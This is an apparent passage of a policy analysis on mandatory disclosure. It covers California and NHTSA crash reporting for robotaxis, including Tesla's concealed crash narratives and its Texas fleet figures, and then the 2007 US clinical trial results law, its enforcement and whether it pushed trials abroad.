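The consequences of a crash report for Pony.ai included losing the right to test, so *r* was much larger than it would have been from bad publicity alone. But the report had this effect because testing required a permit. The company also returned after its suspensions and still held a California permit in March 2025, so it did not leave at the first chance. The business opportunity in China could explain its departure equally well. The report also helped to find and fix a defect before the company left.

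New companies have also arrived since the reporting rules expanded. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test self-driving trucks in California (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The state had previously banned testing of heavy self-driving trucks, so the 2026 rules gave these companies access to a valuable market, and they accepted the additional paperwork. The strongest opposition came from the Teamsters union, which had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed.

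### Why Tesla launched in Austin

Tesla has held a California testing permit for years but has reported no test miles since 2019 and a total of 562 since 2016. In June 2025 it launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. A month later it began a chauffeur service in the San Francisco Bay Area, which it also called a robotaxi service. The human drivers used Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision.

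In the terms used earlier, Tesla was withholding its driverless service from California, and its Bay Area service looked like reclassification. Tesla kept the Bay Area service outside California's rules for autonomous cars by calling the technology driver assistance, as Uber had tried to do in 2016. Tesla had a stronger case than Uber because it told customers the software required supervision, and state regulators accepted that description.

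New York officials accepted a similar argument in 2026, when Tesla was driving its two-seat Cybercabs around the city with a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. The city's transportation department said Tesla was not testing an autonomous system and needed no permit (Khalifeh, 2026, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). Under its 2026 rules, the California DMV can look beyond what a company calls its cars and consider the company's demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media coverage.

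In written comments on California's draft rules in 2025, Tesla objected to "overly burdensome reporting requirements" for crashes and other system failures. Those rules were not yet in force, and Tesla had stopped logging test miles about six years earlier, so the new duties cannot explain why it stopped, although the older duty to report disengagements might. Tesla also questioned in its comments why it should have to test on California's roads at all and why the state should set a minimum mileage. The final rules require 50,000 miles with a test driver before a company can apply to test an ordinary car without one.

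The best evidence that reporting mattered is that Tesla already had a permit to test autonomous cars in California with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In Austin, a safety monitor was present in every crash that Tesla reported up to March 2026. Tesla could have run similar tests in California, though without charging passengers, if it had been willing to report its miles and disengagements.

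Tesla had other plausible reasons for choosing Austin. Its headquarters have been there since 2021, and Texas let it carry paying passengers without first obtaining a series of permits. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has blamed California's long approval process, but Smith told Reuters that "regulators are ready, and they are not", meaning that Tesla was causing the delay. Even if Smith is right, Tesla may also have wanted to avoid disclosure, because the less ready its software was, the more embarrassing its reports would be.

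Tesla is also willing to ask a state for permission when it wants a market. In 2026 it asked Nevada to allow up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas. The state allowed 10, capped their speed at 45 mph and banned airport pickups (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). California's required testing and successive permits probably did more to keep Tesla away than its reporting requirements, but the two are hard to separate because the required test miles only count if a company reports them.

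Musk had repeatedly told investors that a driverless service in California was months away and waiting for regulators. Reuters used the yearly figures in California's old reports to show that Tesla had not done the testing it would need, and the DMV confirmed that Tesla had not applied for the next permit.

### A crash reporting duty in every state

Tesla still had to report crashes after moving to Texas. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes on any public road in the United States. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current requirement. It is the same in Austin and San Francisco, so it gives companies no reason to prefer either city.

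The order covers crashes in which the automation was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Other crashes involving these systems go into monthly reports if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage also go into these reports if the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

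Companies gain less by reclassifying their systems under NHTSA's order than under California's rules, because the order also covers driver assistance systems like Tesla's, though it exempts them from the towing criterion and the monthly reports. A prototype that is meant to become fully automated counts as an automated system from the start. Some companies have still reported automated systems as driver assistance, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the data.

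One of President-elect Trump's transition teams recommended ending the order, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). NHTSA kept it but relaxed it from June 2025, the same month that Tesla launched in Austin. The amendment extended the reporting deadline from one day to five, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Companies no longer had to report a minor bump from another vehicle while their car was stopped, or file a monthly report when they had no crashes. Consumer Reports complained that the changes did little about companies that fail to report.

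These changes probably did little harm, since NHTSA had reviewed thousands of reports and found that those on minor collisions rarely led to further action. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that all the companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, which is about nine people working full time. With so little work involved, a company that objects to crash reporting is more likely to be worried about what the reports reveal than about the paperwork.

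The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive or how many they operate, which is a more serious limitation. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal reports alone, so the counts of 1,352 crashes in California and 237 in Texas do not show that California's robotaxis are more dangerous. In a letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect data on mileage, fleet size and incidents without a crash (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA had already declined to require reports of near misses, saying they would add to the burden. The agency regards the order as a way to get early warning of defects and plans to make it a permanent regulation. Otherwise, the order will expire in April 2028.

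The senators also gave an example of why official definitions matter. In its published safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash against its driver assistance software only if the software was active in the five seconds before impact. If a driver took over ten seconds before a collision, the federal figures would include the crash but Tesla's would not.

### What Tesla's hidden crash reports contained

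The federal order allows companies to claim confidentiality for three items in each report: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. For most of a year, Tesla claimed confidentiality for the narrative of every robotaxi crash. It was the only robotaxi operator to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* (2026). Tesla argued that competitors could use the narratives to judge its progress and that it would "suffer financial harm". People could still see that a crash had happened, how fast the car was going and what it hit, but often not why the crash happened.

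In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 narratives, which covered July 2025 to March 2026. Grouped by cause, they look like this:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle or rider ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The software drove into a stationary object | 5 |
| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the car's path | 1 |
| A car with a punctured tyre hit a kerb | 1 |

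Most of the crashes were unremarkable. In several, a driver ran into the back of a Tesla waiting at a junction, which also happens often to Waymo's cars. Only two people were hurt, both slightly, although one went to hospital. The software's own mistakes caused low-speed collisions with objects such as a chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch and an electricity pole.

In the two crashes with remote operators, the car had got stuck and the safety monitor had asked for help. A remote employee then took control and drove it into a metal fence at 8 mph in one case and a construction barricade at 9 mph in the other. The fence crash caused one of the two injuries. Anyone reading the reports without the narratives could easily have blamed the software. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the software but do not drive the cars.

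Four more reports followed by July, this time with their narratives. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes one in which a remote operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street hit a tree stump. In another, in Dallas, a Tesla drove into a chain across a car park entrance, just as one had in Austin eight months earlier. Crash reports should help people notice repeated mistakes like this. But Tesla does not publish how often its remote operators take over, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate from three crashes.

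The episode counts against the theory that silence is a reliable sign of a bad record. Tesla's record was fairly ordinary and most of the crashes were not its fault, yet it hid the details for months while critics assumed the worst. The episode also shows how a company can respond to a disclosure duty it cannot escape by moving. Tesla filed its reports from Texas as the order required but kept the most informative part confidential. In their June 2026 letter, the senators complained that Tesla still did this for crashes involving its driver assistance software, which is in far more cars. They noted that NHTSA can reject confidentiality claims and asked why it had not rejected Tesla's.

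### Texas starts counting robotaxis

Texas has become slightly less permissive. Its earlier law barred state agencies from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. In 2025 the legislature removed that ban and required companies to get authorization before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver (Texas Senate Research Center, *Bill Analysis*, 2025). The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026.

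A Texas authorization is easy to get. It is free and never expires, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The company declares that its cars can obey traffic law, record data, stop safely after a failure and meet federal requirements, and that they are registered and insured. It must also give the police a plan for how emergency services should deal with the cars. After a collision, it files the same reports as any other driver, but it does not have to report disengagements, immobilizations or braking to the state. The department is unlikely to act unless a car has caused, or could cause, serious injury or death. Even then, it must first give the company time to fix the problem.

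Yet this light rule, which requires companies to list their vehicles, revealed fleet sizes that neither California nor the federal government had made public. On the first day, the list showed that Tesla had just 42 robotaxis in Texas, almost a year after its launch, while Waymo had 577, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). Tesla was therefore running a far smaller service than its Californian rival in the state that was supposedly its haven.

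The fleet has since grown quickly. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that Tesla had registered that many by late November 2026, though riders had recorded seeing only 518 of them. The register counts all cars that may operate, whether or not they are in service.

Tesla's position in California in late 2026 is less clear. In February it had only its entry-level permit and had not applied for any others. Khalifeh wrote in September that Tesla had launched driverless rides in California as well as Texas and Florida. That would have required several new approvals within seven months, so Khalifeh may have meant the Bay Area service, which uses human drivers.

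In September 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 1 million miles without supervision (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). California's new rules would have required Tesla to report those miles to the state if it had driven them there. Neither Texas's authorization law nor the federal order requires a mileage figure, so the public has to rely on Tesla's own figure for its driving in Texas.

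## What the law on reporting clinical trial results achieved

Whoever paid for a clinical trial could long decide whether anyone else saw the result, so doctors had to rely on what drug companies chose to release, like the public with Tesla's mileage in Texas. A 2007 US law required sponsors (the organisations that start and control trials) to report results for most later-stage trials of drugs and medical devices. Reporting then became almost universal for trials behind newly approved drugs, but many other sponsors ignored the law, and the government has never fined any of them.

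### Publication bias

Publication bias arises when researchers are more likely to publish favourable results than unfavourable ones. Suppose a company runs six equally large trials of an antidepressant and measures how many more points patients improve on the drug than on a placebo. The results are 5, 4, 3, 0, −1 and −2 points, an average of 1.5. If the company publishes accurate results from only the first three trials, doctors see an average of 4 points.

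Researchers can create a similar bias within a single trial by measuring many outcomes and reporting the best one. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome. If researchers measure ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such benefit is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22 percent.

Publication bias was severe in psychiatry. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, review earlier research on drugs for depression, anxiety and psychosis. Researchers had published nearly all the trials with positive results. Of the other trials, 80 to 90 percent either went unpublished or were written up as if their results were positive.

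Some of the missing results concerned safety. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over suppressing trial results that showed its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

### What the journals and Congress required

When a sponsor registers a trial and its main outcome in advance, outsiders can notice if the result never appears or the main outcome changes. A 1997 law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. But the law covered only a small number of trials, and Sim and Detmer found that compliance with such laws was incomplete.

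*Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* describes how, from 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration before the first participant enrolled a condition of publication in its member journals. More researchers then registered their trials, but journals still published some unregistered ones, and the policy did not require anyone to post results.

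The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires sponsors to register clinical trials and report their results. It covers nearly all trials of products regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including some trials abroad, but not phase I trials, which are small early tests. Sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, according to UW Clinical Trials' *FDA releases their first public Notice of Noncompliance to a Principal Investigator*. They must post results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. A sponsor can get a delay while its product awaits approval, but must report within 30 days after the product is approved.

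The law is a fairly pure disclosure requirement, because a sponsor meets its duty by reporting its results, even if the treatment failed completely.

A sponsor that misses the deadline faces daily fines only if it has still not complied 30 days after the FDA sends it a formal notice. According to a letter that the FDA sent to a drug company in March 2026, these fines can reach $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, on top of a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations the agency deals with in one proceeding. The government can also withhold federal research funding.

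For years it was also unclear exactly which trials the law covered. The government settled this in a detailed regulation that took effect in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

### Trials behind approved drugs

Zou and colleagues looked at all 142 efficacy trials behind the 37 drugs that the FDA approved for neurological and psychiatric conditions from 2005 to 2014. They counted 41 as subject to the law because these started after 27 September 2007 or were still running that December. The other 101 came before the law.

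Sponsors registered 64 percent of the earlier trials and all of the later ones. They posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 10 percent of the earlier trials and all of the later ones. They posted within 30 days of the drug's approval for 32 of the 41 later trials.

The researchers also compared each published article with the FDA's judgement of the trial. They counted an article as misleading if its conclusion conflicted with the FDA's.

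| FDA's judgement | Accurate article | Misleading article | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, before the law | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Equivocal, before the law | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Negative, before the law | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Positive, after the law | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Equivocal, after the law | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative, after the law | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Doctors could read an accurate article about only 3 of the 13 negative trials from before the law, but about all five from after it. This is encouraging, but five trials are very few. If nothing had changed, the chance of so large a difference in publication would have been about 4 percent. If one of the five had stayed unpublished, the same test would have given a chance of about 29 percent.

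A similar study, *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017), examined 183 trials of heart disease and diabetes drugs and also found improvements. After the law, registration rose from 70 to 100 percent, publication from 89 to 97 percent, and the share of articles that agreed with the FDA's reviewer from 84 to 97 percent. Of the 105 trials from before the law, the FDA judged 80 positive, but 91 of the 93 published articles presented their trial as positive.

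Neither study proves that the law caused these changes. Zou and colleagues had no comparison group of similar trials that the law didn't cover, so they could not make a difference-in-differences estimate. The journals' policy, which began only two years before the law, and academics' campaigning for openness throughout the period may also have contributed. The researchers also looked only at drugs that won approval, so their sample leaves out drugs that companies abandoned after bad results, about which the companies may have more to hide.

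### Fewer positive findings in heart trials

Registration may also have changed what researchers reported from the trials they published. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

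Kaplan and Irvin suspect that registration mattered because it made researchers commit to a main outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. Without that commitment, they could have presented that benefit as the main finding.

Other explanations fit less well, though two are hard to dismiss:

- **Tougher comparisons.** New drugs do worse against a good existing drug than against a placebo, but the share of trials using a placebo barely changed, from 60 to 64 percent.
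- **Industry money.** Companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive findings more common.
- **Unpublished failures.** Researchers published nearly all of the NHLBI's large trials, and hiding failures would have raised the positive share.
- **Better ordinary care.** As heart patients' usual treatment improves, a new drug has less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the fall.
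- **More NHLBI control.** The agency was directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. It may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

The trials' dates also weaken the case for registration. Kaplan and Irvin list start years before 2000, when the registry opened, for 18 of the 25 later trials. Researchers on those 18 could have registered a main outcome before seeing the results, but not before planning the trial. The results were also published by the end of 2007, so the FDAAA cannot explain them.

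Very large trials often fail to find a benefit anyway. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), only 33 of 120 very large trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Registration probably contributed to the fall in positive results among the NHLBI's trials, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Unfavourable findings can be very valuable to patients. One of the later NHLBI trials found that a combined hormone therapy for women increased heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis that estimated a return of about $140 for every dollar spent on the trial. But the NHLBI's researchers would probably have published so large a trial without any law.

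### Late and missing results

The record looks much worse across all the trials that the law covers. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 40.9 percent of these trials and, counting late submissions, for 63.8 percent. They had submitted no results for the other 1,523. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

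After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, 31.4 percent. Experience made a larger difference, with sponsors that had the most registered trials having nearly twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. But once a trial was overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to report it at all. This could be because some companies deliberately withheld results, or because some small companies had closed.

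Missing registry results are a loss even when researchers eventually write an article. DeVito and colleagues cite earlier studies that found registry entries are often more complete than journal articles and are sometimes the only public source of a trial's results.

The share of trials missing results had probably fallen by 2026. The FDA estimated that 29.6 percent of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. A widely used independent tracker put the share at 21.5 percent, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting. The comparable figure in 2019 was 36.2 percent, but the methods differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Results filed years late also reduce the missing share, so these figures do not show that reporting has become more punctual.

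Europe has similar problems. An academic study found that half of Europe's medicine trials were violating a new transparency law (cited in Bruckner, 2026, *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*). In July 2026, after 20 health groups urged it to act, the European Medicines Agency announced measures to improve reporting.

### Enforcement by letter

The FDA had collected no fines by September 2019, although DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by then. An FDA official told them in 2018 that the agency wanted voluntary compliance and focused on trials that posed higher risks or mattered most to public health.

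The FDA has since sent more letters but has still imposed no fines. It usually begins with a pre-notice, which asks a sponsor to check its records. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. A July 2026 copy of the FDA's public list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, shows the same eight notices and no penalty against any of them. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the companies Duchesnay and Addex received further noncompliance letters in October.

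Duchesnay's case shows how slowly this process works. The company had tested a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents and entered results in the registry's system in June 2022, but never completed the submission. The FDA sent its pre-notice nearly four years later, in March 2026, and the letter in October.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. TranspariMED had recommended a similar step and expected it to get hundreds of missing results reported. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind a petition for fines, worried that the effort was "more symbolic than substantive". The FDA had responded to that petition by publishing its pre-notices but refused to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

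TranspariMED blames the agency's caution on a badly written law, which leaves FDA staff to search each trial's files to work out whether the law covers it. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing bad results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, say that in their experience most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibilities, and that some sponsors no longer exist. Duchesnay's half-finished submission fits their account better than Makary's, although a company that wanted to stall might also leave a submission half-finished.

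The FDA's letters seem to work when it sends them. UAEM, the campaign group that filed the petition, found that formal notices were highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. The FDA's list shows a response letter for six of the eight notices.

### Why approved drugs are different

A company that seeks approval for a drug must show its trials to the FDA, whose staff review them in detail. The FDA publishes these reviews after approval, and researchers like Zou use them to find trials that the company never published. By then, the company gains little by keeping a bad result off the registry, and doing so could annoy a regulator it will need again. Approval also removes the main legal ground for delaying results.

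Companies with approved drugs also tend to have staff whose job is to file reports. A university researcher may run one trial, find that the treatment failed and move on to other work. TranspariMED considers deliberate concealment less of a problem in universities, where researchers have little career incentive to report failures. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that only 46 percent of 1,091 trials from seven universities had results on a registry, although the law may not have covered all of them.

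Sponsors also usually complete other trials that the FDA follows closely, and publish the results. *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (RAPS, 2026) describes research on studies that sponsors were obliged to do for the FDA after approval. Sponsors had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and had published the vast majority of the results.

Reporting can be slow even for approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) covers studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. The average time from completion to posted results was always more than a year, and for randomised trials it peaked at 1,226 days in 2020. Many of these delays may have been legal, because sponsors can wait for approval before posting results.

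### The law, the journals and enforcement

The journals were probably responsible for much of the registration. Sponsors had registered 64 to 70 percent of the earlier trials behind approved drugs before the 2007 law applied to them. The law may have brought in the rest, but some of those earlier trials had finished before the journals adopted their policy, so the journals might have raised the figure further without the law.

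The rise in posted results owes much more to the law, because journals never required sponsors to post them. British universities provide a rough comparison. In *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, about 90 percent of overdue trials had no results on the registry, and almost none of those trials fell under a legal duty to post them. Among the American trials that DeVito and colleagues studied, where the duty applied, 36 percent had no results. The law probably explains a large part of this difference, but not all of it, because universities report less than companies anyway.

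The improvement in journal articles is harder to attribute to the FDAAA, which does not require anyone to publish an article or describe a trial fairly in one. The law may have helped indirectly, because a misleading article is riskier when readers can check it against the registry.

The FDA never imposed a fine, though the threat of one may have led some sponsors to report. The legal duty alone was enough to make large companies report if they had approved drugs and a continuing relationship with the FDA. Small or inexperienced sponsors often did not report, and the success of the few formal notices suggests that many more of them would have if the FDA had written to them. A sponsor that wanted to keep a result quiet could usually just not file it, which was much easier than moving the trial abroad.

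## Whether trial reporting rules pushed clinical trials abroad

The 2007 law stops applying to some trials once they move abroad, but the foreign share of trials was already rising when Congress passed it. Most of the evidence points to other causes for that rise. The reporting rules seem instead to have led companies to drop more drug projects, and may have slowed their trials.

### Which foreign trials the law covers

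Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the duty applies to drug trials that assign people to treatments, are not in phase I and study a drug that the FDA regulates. The trial must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- it has at least one site in the United States or its territories;
- the sponsor runs it under an investigational new drug application (IND), which a company files with the FDA before testing a new drug on people;
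- it uses a drug made in the United States and exported for the trial.

This wording applies to trials begun since 18 January 2017, and similar conditions apply to medical devices. The sponsor's nationality doesn't matter. An Indian company testing a drug in Ohio has to report, while an American company testing an Irish-made drug in Poland may not have to.

The National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, interprets the export condition broadly. It counts any manufacturing step in the United States, even packaging or labelling. It also counts the placebo and any rival drug the sponsor uses for comparison.

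Suppose an American company plans a phase II trial of an epilepsy drug at hospitals in Ohio, and a factory in Ireland makes and packs both the drug and the placebo. If the company runs the trial in Poland instead, without an IND, it no longer has to report. But if the factory is in New Jersey, the company still has to report after moving the trial to Poland, because the law covers trials that use pills exported from the United States. The table adds some variations.

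| Trial sites | Source of the drug and placebo | IND | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Ireland | Yes | Yes |
| Poland | Ireland | No | No |
| Poland | Ireland, but with the placebo packed in New Jersey | No | Yes |
| Poland | New Jersey | No | Yes |
| Poland, with a Texas hospital added later | Ireland | Yes | Yes, including the Polish patients |

In the last case, the company must register once it has enrolled its first American participant, and it must report on the whole trial, according to the National Institutes of Health in the registry's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The NIH also confirms that a wholly foreign trial can fall outside the law even if the FDA has already approved the drug. Americans could therefore be taking a drug whose maker has no duty under this law to publish the results of a later trial in Poland.

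Before 2017, companies with failed drugs had even less reason to move their trials abroad. The original law did not require companies to report results from trials of drugs that the FDA never approved, according to *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues. The 2017 regulation ended that exemption.

### Trials were going abroad before the law

In a 2009 study, Seth Glickman and colleagues at Duke University examined 509 industry-sponsored phase III trials from 2007. Companies were running 157 of them (31 percent) entirely outside the United States, and 13,521 of the 24,206 trial sites (56 percent) were abroad, according to Duke Health's summary, *Questions of Ethics and Quality Cloud Globalization of Clinical Trials*.

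Congress passed the law only in September 2007, so companies must have planned most of these trials before it. The law could have accelerated the move abroad but did not start it. The number of researchers running FDA-regulated trials from outside the United States had been growing by 15 percent a year since 2002, while the number based in the United States fell by just over 5 percent over the same period. In 300 articles from leading medical journals, Glickman's team found that the number of foreign trial sites had doubled between 1995 and 2005.

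The number of foreign sites also greatly overstates how many trials could escape reporting. The other 352 trials each had at least one American site, which is enough to bring a whole trial under the law. Some of the 157 wholly foreign trials probably used American-made drugs or had an IND, either of which would also bring them under the law.

The registry made this kind of count possible. In *Interventional clinical trials registered per million population per country worldwide*, Bjerg, Nikolova and Gluud (2025) credit enforceable registration policies with making it easier to assess research around the world. Older data are much less reliable. *Global migration of clinical research during the era of trial registration* (Drain, Parker and colleagues, 2018) starts its analysis in 2006 because sponsors had registered so few earlier trials. The number of registered sites rose 22 percent between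 2005 and 2006 alone, so an increase between 2004 and 2008 could easily reflect better registration rather than more research.

The registry may also miss trials that companies moved abroad to hide. Foreign trials not covered by the law often still appear in it because journals require registration, but a company that never planned to publish might not register its trial. Researchers would then see fewer American trials without seeing more foreign ones.

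Drain and colleagues found that the American share of trial sites fell from 52 percent in 2006 to 43 percent in 2012. Over the same period, the share in other rich OECD countries rose from 33 to 40 percent, and the share in lower-middle-income countries, which then included China, rose from 2 to 4 percent. The estimated change in the number of American sites was −0.5 percent a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The United States lost share mainly because research grew faster elsewhere, rather than because companies closed American sites and reopened them abroad.

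### Why companies chose other countries

Lower cost is the usual explanation for trials moving abroad. Glickman said that a trial participant in India could cost a tenth as much as one in the United States. But cheap labour cannot explain the large share of growth in rich countries. The number of trial sites in Japan, for example, grew by 15.5 percent a year.

Companies can also find patients faster when they recruit in more countries. *Current globalization of drug interventional clinical trials* cites reports that companies finished phase III trials six to seven months earlier in low-cost countries. Those months are valuable because the first drug on a market gains a large advantage over rivals. Many patients in newer trial countries have also never taken a similar drug, which reduces the risk that an earlier treatment will interfere with the results.

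*The changing geography of clinical research* (Haeussler and Rake, 2017) provides the most direct evidence on these motives. It uses the registry to compare how costs, the size of the local drug market and the country's scientific knowledge influenced trial activity from 2002 to 2012 in countries that had previously hosted little clinical research. Knowledge explained the level of trial activity better than costs did. Growth came mainly from phase II trials, which depend more on scientific expertise, rather than from the large and expensive phase III trials, where savings should matter most. India, often named as the main destination, gained only slightly, while trials in South Korea and China grew much faster.

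This is good evidence that trials did not move abroad simply to find cheap patients, but it is weaker evidence about disclosure. Haeussler and Rake compared destinations with one another. An American reporting duty would push trials towards all of them, so it would not explain why trials grew faster in South Korea than in India.

Some critics blame oversight for the move abroad. Public Citizen's *The Ethical Implications of the Global Outsourcing of Clinical Research* (2013) argues that drug companies wanted quicker, cheaper trials with minimal regulation. Kevin Schulman, the senior researcher on Glickman's study, said that well-intentioned policies had made it hard to conduct research quickly in the United States. Ethics review is part of this burden, because a review board must approve any American research on human subjects before it starts. The duty to report results is less of an obstacle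 to a company that wants quick trials, because the report is normally due well after the main data are collected.

China's rise also fits this explanation. Teslo writes in *The Forgotten Files Project* that China has overtaken the United States in active clinical trials, and credits faster and more flexible regulation. Chinese start-ups reportedly begin trials within 18 months of their founding, compared with several years for American ones. But these are largely Chinese companies developing their own drugs, so their success is not evidence that American companies moved.

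### Fewer trials and slower ones

Economists have used the American reporting rules as natural experiments, but mainly to study whether companies continue their projects and how fast they work. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) followed 6,537 drug projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. They expected the 2007 law to reveal the most about diseases where companies ran nearly all the trials, because the journals' policy had already made academic researchers more open. Their difference-in-differences estimate therefore compares diseases with higher and lower shares of company-run trials.

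After the law, companies suspended more projects in the diseases where their share was higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised suspensions by about half a percentage point a year, compared with an average of 11 percent. It also reduced new phase II and III projects by 6.5 percent.

Hsu and colleagues think companies were learning from one another's failures. Before the law, a company was less likely to drop a project after its rivals had dropped theirs, presumably because it then faced less competition. After the law, companies could learn more about why their rivals' projects had failed, and they became more likely to drop their own. The effect was concentrated among companies with weaker records of advancing their drugs.

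The diseases that the researchers treated as open may not have been very open, because the journals' policy did not cover results, and universities posted results less often than companies did. The law's original exemption for drugs that never won approval also kept many failures private. And the researchers followed drug projects rather than trial sites, so a project whose trials moved from Ohio to Poland would normally count as continuing.

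The consequences for patients were mixed. Approved drugs from the more affected companies had fewer reports of serious harm after the law, possibly because those companies had dropped more of their dangerous projects. But growth in the number of active projects also slowed. Hsu and colleagues estimate that matching investment in the slow-growing disease areas to that in the others would have saved 7.6 million years of healthy life. That figure depends on a rough comparison between very different diseases, so I put less weight on it than on the suspensions.

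The 2017 regulation produced a clearer change in disclosure. Cunningham and colleagues found that companies reported 68 percent of phase II trials within two years of completion before the rule and 78 percent afterwards. Reporting rose most for unsuccessful trials, from 60 to 75 percent. Companies also slowed down. The median phase II trial lengthened from 700 days to about 900, and the share of phase I trials with a follow-up trial within a year fell from nearly 70 percent to below 50 percent.

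Cunningham and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which each company would rather see a rival's result before paying for its own trial. In an invented example, a trial costs $40 million and has a 50 percent chance of producing a drug worth $100 million. Starting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = $10 million on average. A rival is testing a drug so similar that both will succeed or both will fail, and the market has room for both. If the company waits a year for the rival's published result, it pays for its own trial only if the rival's drug works. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (100 − 40) = $30 million on average, or $27 million after a 10 percent discount for the delay. Without disclosure, the company would learn nothing by waiting, and the delay would reduce its expected $10 million to $9 million. Disclosure therefore makes waiting the better choice, but if both companies wait, neither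 learns anything.

These estimates mostly compare trials before and after the rule, so something else could have slowed trials down. The share of trials finishing within two years had already dropped for those that began in 2017, so the pandemic is unlikely to be the full explanation. Universities and other non-commercial sponsors reported far more results after the rule, but their trials slowed down much less than commercial sponsors' trials, which suggests that the paperwork was not the cause.

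Aghamolla and Thakor (2022), in *Do Mandatory Disclosure Requirements for Private Firms Increase the Propensity of Going Public?*, found that private drug companies affected by the 2007 law became more likely to sell shares to the public, which meant accepting further disclosure rules. They probably had less to lose from those rules because they had already had to reveal their trials.

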